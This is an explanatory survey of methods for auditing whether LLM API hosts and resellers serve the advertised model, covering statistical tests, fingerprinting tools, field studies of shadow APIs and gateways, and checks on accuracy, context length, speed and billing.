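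Their objection about mixed traffic is harder to answer, and the formula for the MMD shows why. If a provider substitutes another model at random on a share $q$ of requests, the MMD between the service and the reference is

$q^2 \times \mathrm{MMD}(\text{reference}, \text{substitute})$

If a provider substitutes another model on half the requests, the distance is a quarter of what it would be if every request were substituted. At a tenth of requests, it is a hundredth. The auditor can compensate by sending more queries, but the number needed rises steeply as the share of substituted requests falls.

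Another objection is that honest hosts' outputs differ simply because their software and hardware do. This matters most for log probabilities, about which Cai and colleagues changed their minds. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, they concluded that tests on text had serious limits and that log probabilities offered stronger guarantees, though many providers did not supply them. In the revised version, for NeurIPS later that year, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". They find that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that natural variation in production systems makes tests on log probabilities unreliable. They recommend evidence from secure hardware, which only the provider can supply.

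The revised verdict fits the results for 8-bit copies and for small shares of substituted traffic, but it is too pessimistic about detecting cruder cheating. A test costing less than a dollar could distinguish Llama from Mistral or Gemma every time, and could usually detect a 4-bit copy that answered all requests. Other researchers have since found log probabilities more useful for auditing than the revised verdict suggests.

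### What log probabilities add

Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 60 percent and an altered copy gives it 58 percent. An auditor who sees only text needs several thousand answers to detect the difference reliably. An auditor who can see log probabilities can compare the values directly, −0.511 for the original and −0.545 for the copy.

Log probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests to the same model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on which chip handles the request and which other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. An auditor who expects log probabilities to match exactly will therefore flag even services that run the advertised model.

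Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this by averaging. They send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the top candidates. After repeating this, they take each candidate's average log probability in two sets of responses and calculate

$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$

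where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. A permutation test, like the one above, shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would explain.

They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models, many of them barely changed. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method ranked the altered one as more different about 92 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the MMD test. Guessing would give 50 percent. The method could detect a model with a thousandth of its weights removed, while the MMD test could detect the change only when about half were missing. Running the method every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at the prices they assumed for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

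These results are compatible with the claim that natural variation defeats log probabilities, because the two involve different comparisons. Chauvin and colleagues compared a service with its own past, and they simulated the noise from other customers' requests, which averages out over repeated queries. An auditor comparing a host with a reference on a different machine also has to deal with constant differences in chips and software, which averaging makes easier to see because they don't cancel out. The method will show that two systems differ, but not whether the cause is a new model or a new server. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate the two.

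That ambiguity affected their field results. They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. For one endpoint at the host Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the software converts numbers into text. Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the other changes affected the weights.

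Auditors can use this method only where providers return log probabilities. In late 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints they could reach, or 23 percent. These included all the available xAI models, some of OpenAI's, and many open-weight models. Fireworks and Azure returned log probabilities for the top five candidate tokens, xAI for the top eight, and the others for the top 20. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues had listed Nebius as offering no log probabilities, but by late 2025 it was returning them and supplied 36 of the monitored endpoints.

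Auditors can also lose access they once had. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted them. This makes one-token monitoring more expensive. Providers of closed models also have a legitimate reason to restrict log probabilities, since researchers have used them to infer hidden details of a model's design.

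Without log probabilities, an auditor can estimate the probabilities for a single token by asking the same question many times. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", for which each model has its own distribution of answers. Each reply uses only one output token, but the method again repeats a question, which a provider could learn to recognise.

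### Predicting the exact answer

Much of the difficulty comes from the random draw that selects each token, and sometimes an auditor can reproduce that draw. A formula generates the random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict which token an honest service should return.

In common serving software, the model gives each token a raw score $\ell$. The software adds random noise $g$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed and has the weights can calculate the same totals. If the auditor's calculation picks $\hat{t}$ and the service returned $t^*$, the discrepancy is

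$\delta = (\ell[\hat{t}] + T g[\hat{t}]) - (\ell[t^*] + T g[t^*])$

The discrepancy is zero when the service's token matches the trusted copy's, and small when rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A large discrepancy means the service chose a token that should have ranked clearly below the trusted copy's choice. When the service was honest, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the discrepancies over 300 tokens separated 4-bit copies from honest services almost perfectly. With a few thousand tokens, the method could usually also detect 8-bit storage of the model's working memory, which is a smaller change than the 4-bit quantization that the other tests had trouble detecting.

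Karvonen and colleagues' test is also harder to fool. They imagined a provider that runs a 4-bit copy and adjusts the temperature until its answers are, on average, as probable under the reference model as genuine ones. A test based on that average detected the copy at a rate close to chance, while theirs still worked. They argue that the MMD and rank tests are open to the same kind of manipulation, but they didn't test this on either. The rank test seems more vulnerable because its score also averages how expected each token was.

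This only works on ordinary traffic if the host lets customers set the seed and the auditor knows exactly how the host's software uses it. At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so the auditor only has to check whether the service always picks the reference's top choice. Anyone can do this today with an open model. This check would catch a host that had misconfigured the model, but a dishonest host could run the genuine model at zero and a cheaper model at every other temperature.

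### Honest hosts that differ

The more sensitive a test is, the more it matters which services count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen model with the same weights and precision on two widely used software packages, vLLM and Hugging Face's. The largest discrepancies between the two were about as large as those caused by storing the model's working memory at 8 bits. They excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main set of honest services because including them would have hidden the kind of change they wanted to detect. A host using Hugging Face's package could therefore fail the test even if it had saved no resources and had not altered the model. Karvonen and colleagues say users should decide whether such differences are acceptable.

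*Token Arena* (2026), a continuous comparison of AI services, replaces the single pass mark with a scale. It scores each endpoint out of 100 by how closely its token probabilities match those of the developer's own API on 1,024 fixed prompts. An endpoint with 99.5 or more is "faithful", one between 95 and 99.5 has "drifted", and anything lower counts as "quantized or modified". It does not penalise hosts that disclose quantization in the product's name, for example by adding "FP8". This is fairer to honest sellers than treating every detectable difference as a fault, but a score below 95 cannot by itself establish that the model was quantized or modified.

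The scale also depends on a good reference. When the developer doesn't sell access to an open model, *Token Arena* uses the best full-precision endpoint in its own catalogue and marks the result as second-tier. If that endpoint is misconfigured, a host that runs the published weights correctly will get a low score because its outputs differ from the reference.

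## Identifying closed models sold through resellers

Only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 holds the weights, so auditors have to get their reference from the developer's own endpoint. Without the weights, they can't use the rank test or predict exact tokens. They can still use the MMD test, but it may flag an honest reseller that adds a system prompt or converts requests from one format to another. Auditors of resellers have therefore looked for fingerprints, which are patterns that differ between models but persist through such changes.

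A match with the developer's endpoint is weaker evidence than a match with known weights, because the developer could lower its model's precision without telling anyone. An honest reseller's answers would then change too, and the two would still match.

### Asking a model its name

When asked what it is, a model can get even its family name wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) gives 14 examples of models that named the wrong model or maker. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. The usual cause is training on text generated by other companies' models.

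When asked what it is, a model may give the wrong name even if the reseller is honest. A dishonest reseller can also make a substitute give the advertised model's name by writing that name into the system prompt. The question is still somewhat useful because different models make different mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" helped tell models apart when combined with other questions.

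### Crafted questions and a trained classifier

LLMmap, the tool they built, identifies a model from its answers to eight questions:

1. The researchers collected about 50 candidate questions. A good one draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings. The candidates included questions about training data, requests for harmful help (which models refuse in characteristic words), ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. A search kept the eight that worked best together.
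2. They simulated many applications, each combining one of 42 model versions with one of 60 system prompts and a random temperature, and recorded the answers.
3. They trained a small neural network to turn each set of eight answers into a signature, a list of numbers. The training pulls signatures from the same model together and pushes those from different models apart.
4. To identify a service, the auditor asks the eight questions, computes the signature and finds the nearest one in a library.

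A simpler variant skips the library and picks one of the 42 model versions directly. It was right more than 95 percent of the time, though those model versions are now all at least two years old. The variant with the library lets an auditor add new models without retraining the network.

Benchmark evasion is easy because the eight questions are public and few of them look like ordinary traffic. Another problem is that some signature in the library is always the nearest, even when the library doesn't contain the model the service runs.

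### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* fingerprints a model by its answers to questions about obscure facts. Most models give the correct boiling point of water, so that question can't tell them apart. If the compound is sufficiently rare, even a single model will give a different figure each time. *KBF* uses facts between these extremes, on which one model repeats the same answer while other models often give a different one. The answer need not be correct, because the auditor compares the reseller's answers with those of the reference, not with the true values.

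The auditor first prompts the reference to generate such facts in 15 fields, including boiling points, chromosome counts and the release years of programming languages. Each fact becomes a short question with a numerical answer. The auditor usually drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way as the reference, and questions that the reference answers differently when asked again at a higher temperature. The reference then answers the remaining questions once more, so that the auditor can measure how often the new answers differ from the stored ones.

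For Claude Opus 4.6, this left 681 questions and a self-disagreement rate of 4.3 percent. That rate is only an estimate, so the test allows for the highest rate still compatible with it at 99 percent confidence, which works out at about 6.4 percent. Call this $p_0$. If a reseller gives $n$ usable answers and $k$ of them don't match, the p-value is

$\Pr(X \ge k), \quad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_0)$

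and the test flags the reseller if this is below 5 percent. With 681 answers, that takes about 55 mismatches, or 8 percent.

The researchers tried the method on 16 commercial endpoints, treating each in turn as the advertised model and the rest as possible substitutes. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute came from the same price tier or a cheaper one. It also raised no false alarms in the 16 controls, in which the supposed reseller was the reference itself. Sixteen controls are too few to establish a very low false positive rate, because a test that wrongly flagged 17 percent of honest services would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 16. A second run in September 2026, with fresh questions for 28 endpoints, produced no false alarms either.

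To test partial substitution, the researchers replayed stored answers, taking the answers to each batch of up to ten questions from either the genuine model or a substitute. They looked for the smallest share of substituted batches that the test would catch 95 percent of the time after two rounds of questions. The paper's headline figure of 15 percent is the best result from eight pairings. The share ranged from 15 to 34 percent for cheap substitutes and from 22 to 55 percent for substitutes of the same class as the advertised model.

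The method also fails to detect most quantization. It passed all nine hosts that served 4-bit or 8-bit versions of two models. This suits an auditor who only wants to know which model answered, but a reseller that promised full precision could serve a quantized model and still pass.

One audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. In May 2026 the researchers spent $7.07 preparing questions for six flagship models. An auditor can reuse the questions until the reference changes.

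In the field, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Six were sold as Claude models and one as GLM-4.7, while all six endpoints sold as GPT-5.4 passed. The evidence against the seven varies a great deal. One platform's Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference on 47.9 percent of questions. This is well within the range between different models, which was 21 to 56 percent in a separate trial that compared each of four models with the others' stored answers. Two other Opus endpoints barely crossed the threshold, at 8.2 and 9.0 percent.

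### Choices among tools

Many customers use models as agents, which act by calling tools such as a calendar or an email program. *AgentProv* fingerprints a model by its preferences among tools. The auditor asks the model to schedule a team meeting on Thursday at 2pm and offers four calendar tools with different names, such as create_event and schedule_meeting, but identical descriptions. Since no tool is better than the others, a consistent preference reflects the model's training. The auditor shuffles the tools, repeats the request 50 times and counts how often the model chooses each tool. A full audit uses 20 such situations, or 1,000 requests, and usually costs well under a dollar.

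Let $p_{k,a}$ be the share of the reference's choices that go to option $a$ in situation $k$, and $q_{k,a}$ the same share for the service. The distance between them over $K$ situations is

$T = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{a} (p_{k,a} - q_{k,a})^2$

If the reference picks three tools 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time and the service picks them 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time, that situation adds 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08 to the sum. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

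The test distinguished the two models in each of the 630 pairs among 36 open models, and it never flagged a model compared with itself. Using reference answers bought from OpenAI for nine closed models, it also distinguished the two models in each of their 36 pairs, and it accepted the same nine models when OpenRouter sold them.

The test is weaker against partial substitution, and did not detect when GPT-5.4-mini answered 60 percent of requests for GPT-5.4. A reseller could also train a substitute to copy the expected choices. In an experiment, a small Qwen model trained this way passed on the situations it had trained on but failed on new ones, so an auditor should keep some situations secret.

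### When the reference changes

Stored reference answers go out of date when the developer changes its model, as DeepSeek did in October. *KBF* retested its stored answers repeatedly to see how long they lasted. All 16 models matched theirs for seven weeks from 15 March 2026. By the ninth week, the largest Qwen3.5 model disagreed with its March answers 7.8 percent of the time, up from 1.7 percent, and *KBF* found the same shift on the developer's official API. By September, GLM-5's disagreement rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent, more than enough to get an honest reseller flagged.

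The obvious remedy is to query the developer's service and the reseller's at about the same time. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected fresh official answers for each round of their study of 20 resellers. Even so, the official GPT-6 Astra's score on the same 25 questions ranged from 95.2 to 99.2 percent across batches. Collecting fresh answers also doubles the work of each audit and requires an official account, which some buyers can't get.

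### The shadow API study

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access in some places, including China, and their official prices are high for students and small laboratories. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the shadow APIs that people use instead. The team, mostly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, identified these services by checking which ones other researchers had used.

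The researchers began with papers accepted at the ICLR and ACL conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for the addresses of these services, collected further addresses from the code they found, and repeated the search until no new ones appeared. They counted an address only if the code used it in place of the official one but kept the official model's name. They found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

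The team audited three services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They chose popular services that were open to the public and sold all three model families under study (OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek). They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in accuracy. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82 percent through Google and about 37 percent through each of the three services. Its accuracy on a set of legal questions fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. A researcher who tested "Gemini 2.5 Flash" through one of these services would have published badly wrong results about Google's model.

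The team fingerprinted the 24 endpoints with LLMmap, using a library extended to 60 models. Eleven endpoints (45.83 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but at a distance more than 1.25 times that of the official endpoint. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, even though something had badly degraded its medical answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns among the mismatches:

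| Pattern | Example | Price compared with official | Nearest fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash at A | about 7 times | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Discount substitution | GPT-5 at A | the same | GLM-4-9B |
| Resale markup | GPT-4o-mini at H | 1.09 times | Qwen2.5-7B |

The second and third patterns would be profitable frauds if the fingerprints are right, because GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are small open models that cost very little to run. The study describes the model behind the first pattern as cheaper than the advertised one, but its own price list shows Google charging three times as much for input and six times as much for output on Gemini 2.5 Flash as on 2.0 Flash. The reseller therefore did not save money by substituting the newer model, though Service A's customers were overcharged if they wanted the older one.

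The auditors distinguish three conclusions. A difference in accuracy, speed or wording shows only that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service. They report evidence consistent with substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they add that such a match does not prove which model is running. They call it a "deceptive model claim" when a seller offers one model and the fingerprint matches another, but state that this does not establish the seller's intent. "Deceptive" is a strong word for a finding that leaves intent open, and readers who see only the paper's title will probably take it as an accusation of fraud. A reseller may itself have bought from a dishonest supplier. Service E drew on more than 54 upstream suppliers and openly labelled some of its offerings as distilled, reverse-engineered or of undisclosed origin. The auditors tested only those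 it labelled as official.

### What else could cause a mismatch

The significance of the 45.83 percent depends on how often LLMmap wrongly flags honest services. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three endpoints they knew to be honest and found a false positive rate of 3 percent, which would produce about one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints. In *KBF*'s tests, LLMmap misidentified 5 of 16 honest endpoints. That rate would produce seven or eight false alarms among 24, which is close to the 11 endpoints LLMmap flagged.

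A hidden system prompt is one possible cause. The table shows how many services each method wrongly flagged when researchers changed the prompts and settings but not the model.

| Trial | Honest cases | LLMmap | MMD | Rank test | *KBF* | *AgentProv* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KBF*: role prompts, temperatures and added documents | 30 | 19 | 29 | not tried | 0 | not tried |
| *AgentProv*: three system prompts | 15 | 3 | 10 | 8 | not tried | 1 |

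A system prompt containing only a single space made the MMD test flag three of five models. Such additions seem to be common. *AgentProv* compared the token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with what the official templates should produce. It found that 44 percent didn't match, and some of those had a consistent surplus that suggests hidden text.

Each new method does best in the trial its own inventors ran, so the zeros and ones in the table are somewhat suspect. Both methods can also flag genuine models. An instruction to give approximate answers made *KBF* flag a Kimi model, with 20 percent of the model's answers off. A system prompt from an agent framework made *AgentProv* flag two of six unaltered models. System prompts don't explain all of LLMmap's errors, because it flagged three of five models in the first trial without a role prompt.

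A content filter could also cause a mismatch. LLMmap relies partly on how a model refuses harmful requests, so if a reseller's filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the classifier receives a refusal that the model didn't write. None of these papers measured how often this happens, but Wu and colleagues show that the way refusals are counted can change a verdict. They flagged nine resellers when they counted refusals as wrong answers. One of the nine was no longer flagged when they left refusals out, or when they changed 2 of the 25 questions.

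Gaps in the library probably explain the strangest result in the shadow API study. The GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights. Yet on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics exam, they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model that small is very unlikely to do so well. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, scored 3.33 percent on the exam in the same study. The matches were also poor, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. The endpoints may have run a capable model that wasn't among the 60 in the library, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings. In either case, they did differ from the official GPT-5, but the label "GLM-4-9B" is very likely wrong, and so is any estimate of profit based on it.

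Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a more expensive model than the one advertised. For example, the model that service H sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, which costs five times as much from OpenAI. A reseller with a supply of only one model might substitute it out of convenience, but it seems at least as likely that the classifier confused closely related models.

A changed setting can also look like a substituted model. DeepSeek-Reasoner at services A and H matched DeepSeek-Chat, and at A its AIME score fell by 39 percentage points. At the time, the two names referred to the thinking and non-thinking modes of DeepSeek-V3.2. Customers would get the same worse results whether the reseller's software lost the setting that turns thinking on or the reseller turned thinking off to save money.

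Zhang and colleagues similarly suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy collapsed because the resellers served the genuine model with little or no thinking. That may not fully explain the collapse, since the official DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't think before answering, got about 73 percent of the same medical questions right. A limit that cut answers short or a change to the prompt could also have contributed. The three services' answers agreed with Google's at almost identical rates, between 49.57 and 49.65 percent, so the services may have shared a supplier or a fault.

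The strongest case for an actual swap is GPT-4o-mini at service H. Its fingerprint matched Qwen2.5-7B, the MMD test flagged it on both sets of questions, and its mathematics score fell sharply. A hidden prompt might explain one of these results, but it is unlikely to explain all three.

### Twenty resellers, tested twice

Wu and colleagues test whether a reseller provides the advertised model without trying to identify the substitute. For each advertised model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times and compared the reseller's score with the official one. They tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The sample isn't random, because they found the resellers through recommendations and web searches.

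One of the nine flagged resellers sold a Claude Opus 5 that answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 percent for the official model. The gap was almost the same when the team tested it again 11 to 18 days later. Other results changed between rounds. One reseller's GPT-6 Astra scored 71 percent in the first round, 24 percentage points below the official model, but was only 3 points below it in the second. Another reseller's matched the official score at first and then scored 25 points below it. Of the 35 combinations of reseller and model that the team retested, seven gained or lost a flag. These resellers may have changed suppliers, but the team did not retest the official endpoints against themselves in the same way, so nobody knows how many flags would have changed by chance.

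The eleven resellers that the test did not flag may still be substituting models, because the test often misses a close relative of the advertised model. In simulations, it always detected the substitution when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a quarter of the requests for Opus 5. But when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, answered a quarter of the requests for Astra, the test detected it only 4 percent of the time. When Luna answered half of the requests, the test still missed it more than a fifth of the time.

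A low price is probably a reason for suspicion, although tests have also flagged resellers that charge full price. The team flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices and two of the ten that charged the same or more, a difference that would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. *KBF* found a similar pattern on seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 in both a cheap and a more expensive tier. Its test flagged the cheap tier on five of them and the expensive tier on one. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy and concluded that price does not indicate quality, but their analysis covered only 24 endpoints from three sellers and could easily have missed a relation.

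## Measuring accuracy, context length, speed and billing

A service can run the advertised model and still perform badly. An auditor can check accuracy without identifying the model by comparing the service's scores on a fixed set of tasks with the developer's scores on the same tasks.

### Moonshot's verifiers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that buyers had no easy way to check. The company released a test, focused on tool calls, that anyone can run.

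The test first measures whether the host's copy calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's official service. Precision ($P$) is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and recall ($R$) is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines them:

$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$

The test then checks each call against the tool's schema, a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts. For example, a calendar tool that requires a date will reject a call without one.

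Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside a later model, Kimi K2.6, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why. Users had reported odd benchmark scores, many of which Moonshot traced to wrong sampling settings. But Moonshot also found a large gap between its own service and other hosts on one public benchmark, and further testing showed that such gaps were widespread.

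| Check | Task | Fault it can expose | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with various settings | Host doesn't enforce the required temperature and other settings | Must pass |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | Broken image handling | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics with very long answers | Faults in the model's working memory, or damage from quantization | 98.4 |
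| ToolCall | Requests that may need a tool | Missing, unnecessary or malformed calls | Reference for F1 |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming jobs | Failures in long agent tasks | Not published |

The settings check comes first because a host that ignores the temperature setting could get misleading scores on everything else. The mathematics exam is there because small errors may not show in short answers but build up over tens of thousands of tokens.

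The exam has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a service with a true score of 98.4 took it once, chance would typically move the result by about 2 points. Moonshot averages 32 attempts per question, which reduces this to 0.4 points or less. But the whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each.

Moonshot's checks suit hosts that want to find their own mistakes. They offer little protection against benchmark evasion because the questions are public. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it plans to rank on a public leaderboard, but those hosts can run the released checks and dispute its figures.

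### Failing tool calls on vLLM

A contributor to the serving software vLLM ran Kimi K2 on it and tested the model with Moonshot's first verifier. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that this copy made 248 tool calls, 218 of them valid, across 4,000 requests. On the same requests, Moonshot's official service had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid.

The main fault was in the chat template, which needed an option to be set before it would end each prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's template function explicitly declares. Kimi's function did not declare this one, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's words, and the model continued the text instead of replying. The contributor found the cause by building the prompts separately and sending them in finished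 form, which eliminated most of the failures.

A second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message had no text. vLLM turned the empty text into a list, and the template, which was written for plain text, inserted the list's programming notation into the prompt.

The third fault involved the labels on tool calls. Kimi's format is "functions.search:2", but conversation histories from other systems can contain labels such as "search:0", which the model sometimes imitated. vLLM's parser could not read the shorter form and discarded calls that were otherwise valid. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old labels before the model receives them.

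After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The F1 score was 83.57 percent. About a quarter of the calls still failed the schema check, partly because the model called tools that were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked.

These faults would not have saved a host using vLLM any money, since it would have paid to run the full model while delivering a service that could barely use tools. Even after the repairs, its score would have been lower than Moonshot's because the official service included software that didn't come with the weights. A host that promises only "Kimi K2" could reasonably object to being judged against the model plus the Enforcer, although the distinction matters little to a customer whose tool calls fail.

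Serving software can also change accuracy on ordinary questions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a comparison of five packages running the same weights at the same precision and on the same hardware, in which one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points. Some of the difference came from default settings that a host could correct, and some from rounding in the optimizations that speed up serving. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) finds the largest effects in reasoning models, which write long passages before answering.

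An auditor needs a tolerance for accuracy as well as a target. *Token Arena* found that AIME 2025 scores varied by 9.5 points across 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b. That difference is about three questions, so it means little unless the auditor repeats the exam many times at each endpoint.

### Ten gateways

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a tool called GateScope to test identity, memory, billing and speed together. They used it on ten commercial gateways, whose names they disguised.

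GateScope identifies models with 55 questions, called probes: 15 AIME mathematics problems, 10 graduate-level science questions, 15 questions about events between 2021 and 2025, and 15 that require the model to connect geographical facts. One of the geography questions asks for the highest geographic feature associated with the area where Starbucks began. The model has to work out Seattle, then Washington State, then Mount Rainier. It must return its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format, so the software can measure whether the answer is right, how many steps it took, how long they were and whether they used mathematical notation.

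The team collected 12 answers to each probe from the official services of 24 models, or 15,840 in all. For each model, they trained a classifier to distinguish that model's answers from those of the other 23. On answers kept out of training, the average F1 score was 0.932, or 0.968 with the 12 most useful probes for each model. The classifiers did not identify any of five additional models as one of the original 24.

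They then sent each gateway every probe five times per model, giving 275 answers. According to an appendix, they used only the 12 selected probes, but the published percentages fit 275 answers. The table shows results for the official service and seven of the ten gateways. The memory column shows how often GPT-4o correctly recalled a fact at the end of a long conversation.

| Service | Identified as GPT-5 | Identified as GPT-4o | GPT-4o memory, out of 10 | GPT-4o overbilling |
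|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 97.09% | 98.18% | 10 | 0 |
| `o*er` | 97.09% | 93.09% | 10 | 0 |
| `z*ng` | 94.91% | 95.27% | 9 | 0 |
| `o*ey` | 92.00% | 90.18% | 7 | 62.8% |
| `a*ix` | 70.91% | 88.00% | 9 | 7.6% |
| `a*yi` | 48.00% | 62.18% | 3 | 0 |
| `o*ub` | 34.91% | 86.18% | 8 | 0 |
| `b*ie` | 13.09% | 46.91% | 8 | 0 |

At `b*ie`, the classifier attributed only 36 of 275 answers to GPT-5, compared with 267 at the official service. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but substitution isn't the only possible cause. The gateway's other models all scored poorly too, between 38 and 63 percent. They include GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, which a gateway would gain little by replacing. Something that affected every request, such as an added system prompt, could explain part of the pattern.

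The evidence against `o*ub` is more suggestive, even though its GPT-5 result was less extreme. Its answers matched the advertised model 78 to 90 percent of the time for every model except two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5 (35 percent) and o3 (39 percent). A hidden prompt would probably have affected the other models too. The gateway may have replaced these two models or run them with less reasoning.

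Lin and colleagues validated the classifiers only on official services and did not measure how often an honest gateway fails their test. This matters because LLMmap, the earlier fingerprinting tool, had trouble with changed prompts. The percentages also do not estimate how many requests a gateway substituted, since a classifier can reject a genuine answer that is unusually short or badly formatted.

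### Memory and context length

A gateway can save money by quietly deleting the early part of a long conversation before passing it to the model. GateScope tests for this with a 25-turn conversation. The user first tells the model that it is a toy expert whose favourite toy is LEGO, then discusses plastics for eight turns. At turn 10, the user asks for the model's professional identity, and at turn 11 changes its favourite toy to Transformers. After twelve turns of questions about electric vehicles, the user spends the last two turns asking for the model's identity and current favourite toy. Lin and colleagues ran the conversation five times for each model at each gateway.

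The official GPT-4o passed every check. Through `a*yi`, GPT-4o passed only three of the ten checks in the last two turns, which fits either a weaker model or a shortened history. The official results are needed as a baseline because some genuine models also fail some of these checks. OpenAI's own GPT-4o mini passed only three of the last ten, so the same result through a gateway would not indicate a fault. Through `o*ey`, GPT-4o mini passed eight, which suggests that the gateway was running something other than the standard service.

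The test can't verify an advertised context length. According to the study's token counts, an average request contained fewer than 6,000 tokens, while GPT-4o accepts 128,000. A gateway that cut every conversation at 30,000 tokens would have passed. To check the limit, an auditor has to send a document of nearly the advertised length and ask about facts placed at several points in it. If the gateway can't recall any facts from before a certain point and the official service can, the gateway has probably cut the text. The limit is worth testing at ordinary hosts too, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts can offer the same open model with different context lengths.

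### Speed

Auditors usually measure the time to the first token separately from the rate at which the remaining tokens arrive. Suppose a service sends 1,001 tokens, the first after 0.8 seconds and the last after 3.3. After the first token, it delivered 1,000 tokens in 2.5 seconds, or 400 per second. Dividing all the tokens by the full 3.3 seconds gives 303 per second. A seller and a buyer could each quote one of these figures honestly and disagree about whether the service meets a promise of 350 tokens per second.

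*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* finds that most hosts charge within 5 percent of the official price for popular open models but differ much more in speed. In *Token Arena*'s comparison of 19 gpt-oss-120b endpoints, the slowest responses took 2.9 times as long at the worst endpoint as at the best. An average would not show this difference, which matters to customers whose software has to wait for every answer.

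GateScope measures how consistent a service's speed is by repeating the same request and calculating the coefficient of variation:

$CV = \frac{\sigma_T}{\mu_T}$

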